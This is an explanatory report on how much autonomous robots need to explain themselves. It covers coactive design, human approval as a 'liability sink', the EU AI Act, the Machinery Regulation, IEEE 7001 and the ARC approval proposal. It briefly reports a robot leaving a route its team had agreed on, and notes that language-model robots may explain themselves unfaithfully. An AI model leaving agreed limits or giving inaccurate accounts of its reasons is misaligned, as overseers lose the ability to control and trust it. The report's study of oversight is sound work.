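Limits also work only if the robot keeps to them or reports when it can't. In the virtual mission by Kox and colleagues, the team had agreed on a strict route, and the robot left it. Such an agreement can make a departure more alarming, because people know that something unusual has happened but not why. People need fewer explanations when they have agreed on limits, but the ones they still need are more important.

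### Interdependence instead of levels of autonomy

A perfectly reliable robot can still be a bad partner. In a block-collecting experiment by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, the software agent never made a mistake, yet at its highest level of autonomy it got in people's way and duplicated their work. Nobody could have predicted this from the agent's individual performance, because the problems arose in its interaction with people.

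The same researchers had already argued that levels of autonomy are the wrong basis for designing such systems. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) points out that a machine's autonomy depends on the task and the situation. Almost any machine is fully autonomous if the task is small enough. Some of the driverless cars in the Urban Challenge, a race organised by the US defence research agency DARPA, could follow a road but not cope with traffic, so they were fully autonomous at following an empty road but only semi-autonomous at the race.

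Sheridan and Verplank intended their ten levels to describe a single decision. Later researchers applied them to whole systems of people and machines, and Sheridan remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

Johnson and colleagues also object that the levels don't tell a designer what will happen if a machine takes over another step. Suppose the hospital cart used to list possible routes and wait for the porter to ask it to choose one. If it now chooses without being asked, it moves up the scale, and the porter can no longer influence the choice or see the alternatives. A designer could show the porter the alternatives again and still let the cart choose.

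*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) proposes that designers start from interdependence, which it defines as the relationships people and robots use to manage their dependence on each other in a joint activity. Some dependencies are "hard" because the work can't happen without help. A cart that can't open doors, for example, needs someone to open them. Others are "soft" because help is useful but not essential. The cart can find its own way round a spill, but it will arrive sooner if a nurse warns it.

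To work well together, each partner needs three things from the other. Observability means being able to see the relevant parts of the other's situation and knowledge. Predictability means that each can rely on the other's actions when planning their own, for instance because they have agreed on them beforehand. Directability means being able to influence what the other does. For the porter and the cart, this could look as follows:

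| | What the porter needs from the cart | What the cart needs from the porter |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | Which errand it is on | Whether the porter has already taken saline to ward 6 |
| Predictability | That it restocks the wards before 8 a.m. | That the porter leaves the service lift free at that time |
| Directability | A way to recall it | A response when it asks for help with a door |

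Most arguments about transparency consider only what people need to know about the robot and omit the right-hand column. Johnson and colleagues add that designers should aim for enough of each quality rather than as much as possible, because too much information can also cause problems.

They reinterpret the Atacama study in these terms. The scientists in Pittsburgh could not see the rover's surroundings (observability) or tell why it made certain decisions (predictability). They also had no authority over some actions that only the rover could perform, so a better explanation would not have let them correct those actions.

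The evidence for the method is limited. Johnson and colleagues used it in DARPA's Virtual Robotics Challenge, a competition with simulated robots, and their team came first out of 26 teams from eight countries. But we can't tell from a competition how much of a team's success came from its design method and how much came from having good programmers.

Their objection shows that more autonomy doesn't automatically require more understanding. A cart that moves laundry through an empty basement at night may be highly autonomous, but nobody has to coordinate with it. A less autonomous cart that shares a narrow ward with nurses may have to give them much more information. Autonomy still matters because giving a robot another decision to make changes who depends on whom. Johnson and colleagues quote Sheridan and Verplank's own prediction that more sophisticated computer control would increase the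 need for better interaction between people and computers.

### Approval without evidence or time

Organisations often respond to doubts about an autonomous system by requiring a person to approve its actions. Dykstra argues that this can make matters worse when the person lacks the evidence, time or authority to judge what the system proposes. That person becomes what Dykstra calls a "liability sink", someone who bears responsibility for the system's actions without being able to understand, challenge or control them.

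Dykstra gives the example of an operator supervising a software agent that defends a computer network. The agent proposes an action, with a summary it wrote itself. The operator is under time pressure and sees neither the evidence nor the alternatives the agent rejected. If the operator approves and the action cuts off legitimate users, the records will show that a human authorised it. An operator who sees the evidence only after an irreversible action is in no better position.

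The paper's argument is conceptual, and its examples come from software and an insulin delivery system, not from mobile robots. But a hospital could easily create the same problem. If a porter has half an hour per shift to approve 200 trips, that leaves nine seconds for each, which may be enough to read "saline to ward 6" but not to check whether ward 6 has moved.

A robot's good record makes it even harder for people to exercise judgement. After a hospital robot has made 1,000 correct deliveries, a porter who knows nothing else about the next trip has every reason to approve it. If that trip goes wrong, the hospital can blame the porter for a decision that anyone with the same information would have made.

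Dykstra proposes giving the person enough evidence, time and authority to make a real decision, and requiring approval only for actions that need it, such as those that are hard to reverse. The managers who set the limits and accepted the cart's record as sufficient, rather than a porter who pressed a button 200 times, would then be responsible for the cart's other trips.

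## How do laws and standards tie transparency to autonomy?

Legislators and standards bodies have started to prescribe what robots must reveal, so a hospital that buys a robotic cart can't decide everything about its transparency for itself. Several of these rules mention autonomy. A rule that required more autonomous robots to be more transparent would turn the need for better understanding into a legal duty. But a rule can mention autonomy and still depend mainly on something else, usually risk.

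A rule that ties transparency to autonomy can have different results from one that ties it to risk. A laundry cart that starts to choose its own route through an empty basement becomes more autonomous but hardly more dangerous, and a rule based on autonomy would then require more transparency from it. A hoist that lifts patients out of bed while a nurse holds down a button has almost no autonomy, but a rule based on risk would require more transparency from it than from the cart, because a fault in the hoist could kill someone.

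### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, reserves its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems. These include AI for purposes the Act lists, such as remote biometric identification, and some AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. A robot is not high-risk just because it works near people, as Eide and Holt point out in *ARC* (2026), a proposal for approving robots.

Article 13 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the companies that develop high-risk systems (providers) to make them transparent enough for the organisations that use them (deployers) to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that cover a system's accuracy, its limitations and the oversight it needs. The article applies to a system because it is high-risk, and does not mention autonomy. The information goes to the hospital, which may or may not pass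 it on to the porter.

Autonomy appears in the next article, on human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text with the amendments of July 2026, requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build these measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to take. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

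- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override what it does
- stop it safely

Only some of these abilities depend on understanding the system, and Article 14 does not explicitly require the system to give reasons for each decision. The measures as a whole must match the level of autonomy, so a manufacturer could compensate for a cart's greater autonomy with a better stop button or more training for porters. Under Article 14, greater autonomy therefore increases the need for oversight, but not necessarily the need for explanations.

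The article lists autonomy separately from risk, which suggests that legislators thought autonomy mattered in its own right. However, the stated aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If autonomy matters only through those risks, the laundry cart's new ability to choose a route would justify little extra oversight, because it hardly affects them.

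### When the Act will reach robots

Neither article binds anyone yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before that date. The reason given in its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, is delays in writing standards and setting up national authorities. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, therefore gives 2028 as the expected year for the Act to take full effect.

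The Omnibus also changed which law will contain the duties for most robots. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines will be part of the EU's Machinery Regulation, instead of applying through the AI Act. The European Commission must write these requirements to reflect the Act's rules for high-risk systems, including Article 14, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. Robots that count as medical devices stay under the AI Act.

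Even in August 2028, the Act will not cover every high-risk product on sale. If a manufacturer lawfully sold one unit of a model before the duties start, it can keep selling identical units without meeting those duties until it significantly changes the design. A medical robot that first goes on sale in July 2028 could therefore still be sold in 2032 without the oversight features that Article 14 requires. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

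### What machines must tell operators

The EU's Machinery Regulation contains the closest legal counterpart to the claim that people need to understand a robot's decisions better as it becomes more autonomous. Its main provisions apply from 20 January 2027, according to *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* (Murphy, 2026). The regulation replaces a directive that has governed machine safety in the EU for nearly 20 years.

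One of the ergonomic principles in the consolidated text on EUR-Lex covers machines that have, at least in part, "self-evolving behaviour or logic" and can work at more than one level of autonomy. Where relevant, manufacturers must adapt these machines to communicate their planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way, "such as what it is going to do and why". The machines must also respond to people appropriately, for example through words, gestures or movements.

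This duty applies only to autonomous machines, but autonomy alone is not enough to trigger it. A cart that follows fixed, hand-written rules could be highly autonomous and still fall outside the duty because it has no self-evolving behaviour. It is less clear whether the duty covers a learned policy that no longer changes after training. The regulation also does not require a machine to explain more when it makes more decisions on its own.

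"Operators" are the people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move a machine. They include a porter who sends the cart on errands, but not a patient who meets it in the corridor. The regulation calls anyone in a machine's danger zone an "exposed person", and the duty to communicate planned actions does not mention exposed persons.

The duty's purpose is also narrower than better supervision, since it belongs to a set of ergonomic principles meant to reduce operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress. Another of these principles requires manufacturers to avoid monitoring that needs lengthy concentration, which Bainbridge thought people could not do. A separate provision forbids overloading operators with information.

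The requirements apply only when the corresponding hazard exists, and if the state of the art makes an objective impossible to meet, the manufacturer only has to come as close as possible. The maker of a robot with a learned policy could argue that nobody can yet reliably explain why it makes its decisions. The robot would still have to convey what it was going to do, which is often easier.

The regulation requires different information for the supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine, which is a mobile machine with a mode in which it ensures its own essential safety functions without an operator's constant involvement. Where a supervisory function is relevant, the supervisor must receive a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning, and an alert when a dangerous or unforeseen situation requires them to step in. The machine must not be able to run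 when the supervisory function is switched off.

This duty depends on autonomy alone, but it covers only what the machine is doing, not why. The omission makes sense because the supervisory function only allows the supervisor to stop or start the machine, or move it to a safe position. A person who can't choose another route for the cart has less need to know why it took this one, though they may still need to know some of the reasons to judge whether an odd movement justifies stopping it.

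Manufacturers have asked to postpone parts of the regulation. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports that four industry associations requested at least 24 more months for some provisions on AI, partly because the meaning of "self-evolving" safety software was unclear. The European Trade Union Confederation opposed the delay. A later joint paper, CEMA's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026), asked only for more time on cybersecurity. Neither request targeted the duty to communicate planned actions. Interempresas' *Almacenes automáticos y Reglamento (UE) 2023/1230*, an article on automated warehouses, still gives 20 January 2027 as the starting date.

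### Aircraft and weapons

The Omnibus also now requires the European Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules for AI safety components under several parts of EU aviation law. The idea that oversight should match risk, autonomy and context may therefore enter aviation through rules written specifically for aircraft and air traffic.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency sorts AI by how much it takes over from people. In the agency's 2024 guidance, level 1 AI assists a person, level 2 AI works with a person as a team, and level 3 AI acts largely by itself. The agency distinguishes explanations for pilots and other users during operation from explanations for engineers and investigators. The guidance covers only levels 1 and 2, so the agency had not yet stated how much the most autonomous systems should explain.

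The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. The directive requires both kinds to have controls that trained operators can readily understand and that give feedback on the weapon's status. With some exceptions, autonomous weapons also need a special review by senior officials. Under this directive, greater autonomy adds a stage of approval but doesn't raise the standard for the operator's controls.

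### Five groups with different needs

Some rules on robot transparency depend on who uses the robot and what they might believe about it, and have little to do with autonomy. One of the British principles of robotics, which a research funding council published in 2011, is that designers should not make robots that exploit vulnerable users by deceiving them, and that a robot's "machine nature should be transparent". A furry toy that purrs when somebody strokes it makes almost no decisions, but it could still break this principle if it led a confused patient to believe it was alive.

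The most detailed standard on the subject is IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard from the engineering body IEEE. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes it in draft form. It applies to any system that can make decisions by itself, and defines transparency as honest, relevant information about the causes of the system's behaviour, in a form that is meaningful to the person who receives it.

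The draft names five groups of such people:

- Users need to understand what a robot is doing and why, and to predict what it will do.
- Bystanders and the wider public need to recognise it as a machine and know what data it collects about them.
- Safety certifiers need evidence that it works correctly and suits its purpose.
- Accident investigators need to reconstruct what happened and, ideally, how the robot decided what to do.
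- Lawyers and expert witnesses need to interpret the investigators' findings and examine how the company managed quality and risk.

The draft has a separate scale for each group, from 0 (no transparency) to 5. Winfield and colleagues give shortened versions of two of these scales for robots:

| Level | For users | For accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
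| 2 | An interactive version of the manual | A timed log of sensor readings, commands and motor outputs |
| 3 | An answer to "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if ...?" | The reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

A robot complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so a good manual could be enough. Winfield and colleagues therefore consider it misleading to call a robot "compliant" without listing its level for each group. They recommend using an ethical risk assessment to decide which levels a robot needs. The assessment covers physical dangers and harms such as deception and loss of privacy. They expect safety-critical robots to need higher levels.

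This makes risk the official basis for choosing a level, but autonomy still matters in one of the examples. A fictional company plans a cleaning robot for hospitals and care homes. It decides that the robot needs neither of the two question-answering functions for users, because it will have only a few behaviours, which lights and sounds can indicate. The company also does not think accident investigators need a log of the robot's reasons, because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn. These reasons concern how much the robot decides and how predictable it is, not how badly it could hurt someone.

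### A care robot that starts to decide

This invented example applies the five groups to two versions of a robot that helps an older person at home. The first brings tablets or a glass of water when the resident or a carer tells it to. The second has the same body but decides for itself when to bring the tablets, whether the resident has fallen, and whom to call.

| Group | The robot follows commands | The robot decides by itself |
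|---|---|---|
| Users | A manual, and a signal when it cannot carry out a command | Also why it brought the tablets now, and what it would do after a fall |
| Bystanders | That it is a machine, and what its camera records | The same, plus notice if it now watches all the time |
| Certifiers | Evidence that it moves safely and carries out commands correctly | Also evidence of how often it misses falls or brings tablets at the wrong time |
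| Accident investigators | A log of commands, sensor readings and movements | Also its decisions and the reasons for them |
| Lawyers | The company's quality records and risk assessment | Also the investigators' account of how it decided |

Greater autonomy adds most to what users and investigators need to know. When a care robot brings tablets only on request, the resident knows why they arrived. If the robot decides when to bring them, the resident may wonder whether it has no record that they already took them. Winfield and colleagues suggest that a person should be able to ask a care robot, "what would you do if I fell down?" The resident could learn from the manual that the on-request robot would do nothing, but the more autonomous robot's answer affects whether they should also wear an alarm button.

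Suppose the resident takes the morning tablets twice. If the robot follows commands, its log might show that a carer requested the tablets at 8:00 and the resident requested them again at 8:20. Investigators can then ask both of them what happened. If the robot decides by itself, the same kind of log shows two trips to the cupboard and no commands. A log of decisions would also show that the robot chose to bring the medicine both times. Only a log that included its reasons would show that it had no record of the first dose, perhaps because someone was blocking the camera when the resident swallowed it.

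Bystanders' need for information changes least as a robot becomes more autonomous. A visiting neighbour wants to know whether the robot is filming, which depends more on its sensors than on its decisions. The neighbour could deserve more information about a command-following robot whose camera is always on than about a self-directed robot with a simple heat sensor.

Greater risk can also increase these needs, even when autonomy stays the same. If the first version could also lift the resident out of a chair on command, it would still decide almost nothing, and the resident wouldn't need to ask why it lifted them, since they told it to. But certifiers would have to know how much force it can exert and what it does if its motor fails, and investigators would need a record of the forces it exerted.

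In 2021, Winfield and colleagues considered levels 3 and 4 for users to be beyond the state of the art. Robots with language models can now easily answer "why did you just do that?", though not necessarily faithfully. A fluent answer could seem to pass the standard's basic test, which is whether a required feature is demonstrably present. But the draft also requires the information to be honest, so an assessor would have to check the answers against the robot's behaviour.

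### Recorders for accident investigation

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed in 2017 that robots should carry an "ethical black box", modelled on the flight data recorders in aircraft. It would continuously record a robot's sensor readings and relevant internal data, so that investigators could later find out what the robot did and why. Winfield and colleagues consider such recorders essential, and say that aviation's investigation methods have helped make modern air travel safe.

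The IEEE standard's working group debated whether a robot should provide raw logs or an interpretation of events, because a system that interprets its own behaviour can introduce errors or bias. Investigators may need both, since the robot's account can help them make sense of thousands of readings and the raw log lets them check that account.

A recorder is useful even if a robot runs on a learned policy and can't accurately explain its decisions. The recorder can log the camera images, the software version and what the robot did. Engineers can then run the same software on those images and test what would have changed the robot's action.

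The Machinery Regulation has a similar but narrower requirement. Control systems of machines with self-evolving behaviour and varying autonomy must allow data to be recorded on how safety software makes safety-related decisions. Manufacturers must ensure that the data is kept for a year after collection. The data is only for showing a national authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine meets the regulation's requirements. The provision does not give a resident, their lawyer or the care home a right to see it. If the software that plans the robot's errands performs no safety function, a log of safety decisions also might not explain why the robot brought the tablets twice.

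Recorders also conflict with privacy. The company with the fictional cleaning robot promises its log will contain no personal data. A company with a care robot could hardly promise the same, because people investigating a resident's fall would want images from the bedroom. Designers could keep only the last few minutes before an accident, but the causes of a mistaken decision about medicine may go back days. More autonomy makes this conflict harder to resolve, because more of what the robot has observed affects its actions.

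### A proposal that grades autonomy

In September 2026, Eide and Holt of the company Wybe Labs published Autonomous Robotics Compliance (ARC), a proposal with no legal force. It would require tests of the AI model, then an independent assessment of the whole robot, then permission for one particular robot to do one type of task at one site. A robot could therefore have more freedom in a warehouse than in a care home, even if its abilities were the same in both.

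Eide and Holt grade these permissions from A0 to A5. At A0, a person operates the robot remotely. A1 is assisted work, A2 is supervised autonomy, A3 is conditional autonomy and A4 is high but limited autonomy. A5 is open autonomy, without supervision or set limits, and ARC has no route to approval for it. Eide and Holt argue that the available evidence can't yet support an A5 permission.

Contact with people lowers the maximum. A robot that physically assists someone, for example by helping them stand, can't go above A2 and needs live supervision. If it performs clinical actions on the body, the maximum is A1, and healthcare staff remain responsible for them. A care robot might deliver meals at A3, help a resident out of a chair at A2 and assist with an injection at A1. Robots that keep learning have further limits, down to A2 for those that learn from a whole fleet without separate approval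 at each site.

These limits apply however well the robot explains itself. A robot that gave perfect reasons for every movement would still need live supervision to help a resident stand. Eide and Holt justify the limits on contact by arguing that robots can't reliably supply the necessary knowledge of the situation. In support, they cite a study of older people's perceptions of social robots, which is better evidence of what people will accept than of what robots can do.

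ARC includes transparency in its assessment of the whole robot. After acting, the robot should be able to summarise its reasons, for example that it took another route because an obstacle blocked the first. Assessors would check whether supervisors without technical training can audit these summaries, and whether the summaries match what the robot did. In healthcare, transparency counts double and has a minimum score. These requirements depend on the sector, and Eide and Holt do not propose a higher minimum for A4 than for A2.

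Good transparency can't make up for other weaknesses. In one invented example, a meal-delivery robot scores 870 for transparency but only 720 for coping with unfamiliar situations, below the minimum of 750. Although its average is 857, it receives only a conditional result and starts at A2.

Eide and Holt write that the evidence of reliability required in ARC should "increase monotonically with the autonomy level", because a robot acting by itself can do more harm before anyone intervenes. To earn A3 for work near people in a care home, a robot would need at least 400 supervised hours, no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, and no unresolved incidents at or above the level of a near miss or minor injury. It would also have to follow a set procedure in at least 98 percent of the situations it could not handle.

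The required 400 hours are too few to show that a robot meets the limit of 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, which amounts to one intervention in that time. Even with none, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 400 hours, or 0.75 per 100, by the same 95 percent standard as for the hospital cart's delivery record. To rule out a rate above 0.25, the robot would need about 1,200 hours without an intervention. Eide and Holt acknowledge that they have not tested their thresholds empirically.

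The intervention rate also depends on how well the supervisor understands the robot. A supervisor who can't tell an unusual action from a wrong one may let both pass, which would make the robot's record look better than it should. Transparency could initially raise the number of interventions by helping supervisors notice mistakes. A hospital that wants to use intervention rates as evidence therefore has to check whether its supervisors understood the robot well enough to know when to step in.

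### Which rules rest on autonomy?

The table uses the laundry cart and the patient hoist again to show what happens to each rule's requirements if only a robot's autonomy or only its risk increases.

| Rule | More autonomy, same risk | More risk, same autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | No change | Applies once the system is high-risk |
| AI Act, Article 14 | More oversight if the system is already high-risk, but not necessarily more explanation | More oversight |
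| Machinery Regulation, planned actions | Can begin to apply if the machine also has self-evolving behaviour | No higher standard of explanation |
| Machinery Regulation, remote supervisor | Can begin to apply once a mobile machine has an autonomous mode | No higher standard of information |
| US weapons directive | A special review, but the same basic requirements for controls | No separate scale of transparency |
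| British principle on deception | No change | Depends on the user's vulnerability |
| IEEE 7001 | No automatic change | Usually higher levels |
| ARC | More evidence of reliability | Lower maximum autonomy for close contact |

The Machinery Regulation's duty to communicate planned actions comes closest to being based on the claim that people need to understand a robot's decisions better as it becomes more autonomous. The duty applies to machines partly because of their autonomy, and it requires reasons for the planned actions. But it sets a threshold and does not require better explanations as autonomy increases further. The duty to inform a remote supervisor also depends on autonomy, but it supports only the weaker claim that people need to see what an autonomous machine is doing.

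Article 14 is based partly on autonomy, but it covers oversight as a whole and is meant to reduce risk. Article 13 and IEEE 7001 are based mainly on risk, although the standard's cleaning-robot example shows that designers may consider autonomy when they decide what people need to know. Autonomy is central to ARC, but there it determines how much proof of reliability a robot needs. The British principle is about deception, so it is based on neither autonomy nor a general assessment of risk.

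Risk is a sensible basis for deciding how much effort to put into transparency, because a wrong dose of medicine is worse than a late load of laundry. It is less useful for deciding what to reveal. The patient hoist and the self-directed care robot may be equally dangerous, but the nurse needs to know the hoist's weight limit, while the resident needs to know when the robot will call for help. A rule based only on risk could require a detailed explanation from both without specifying the different information each person needs.
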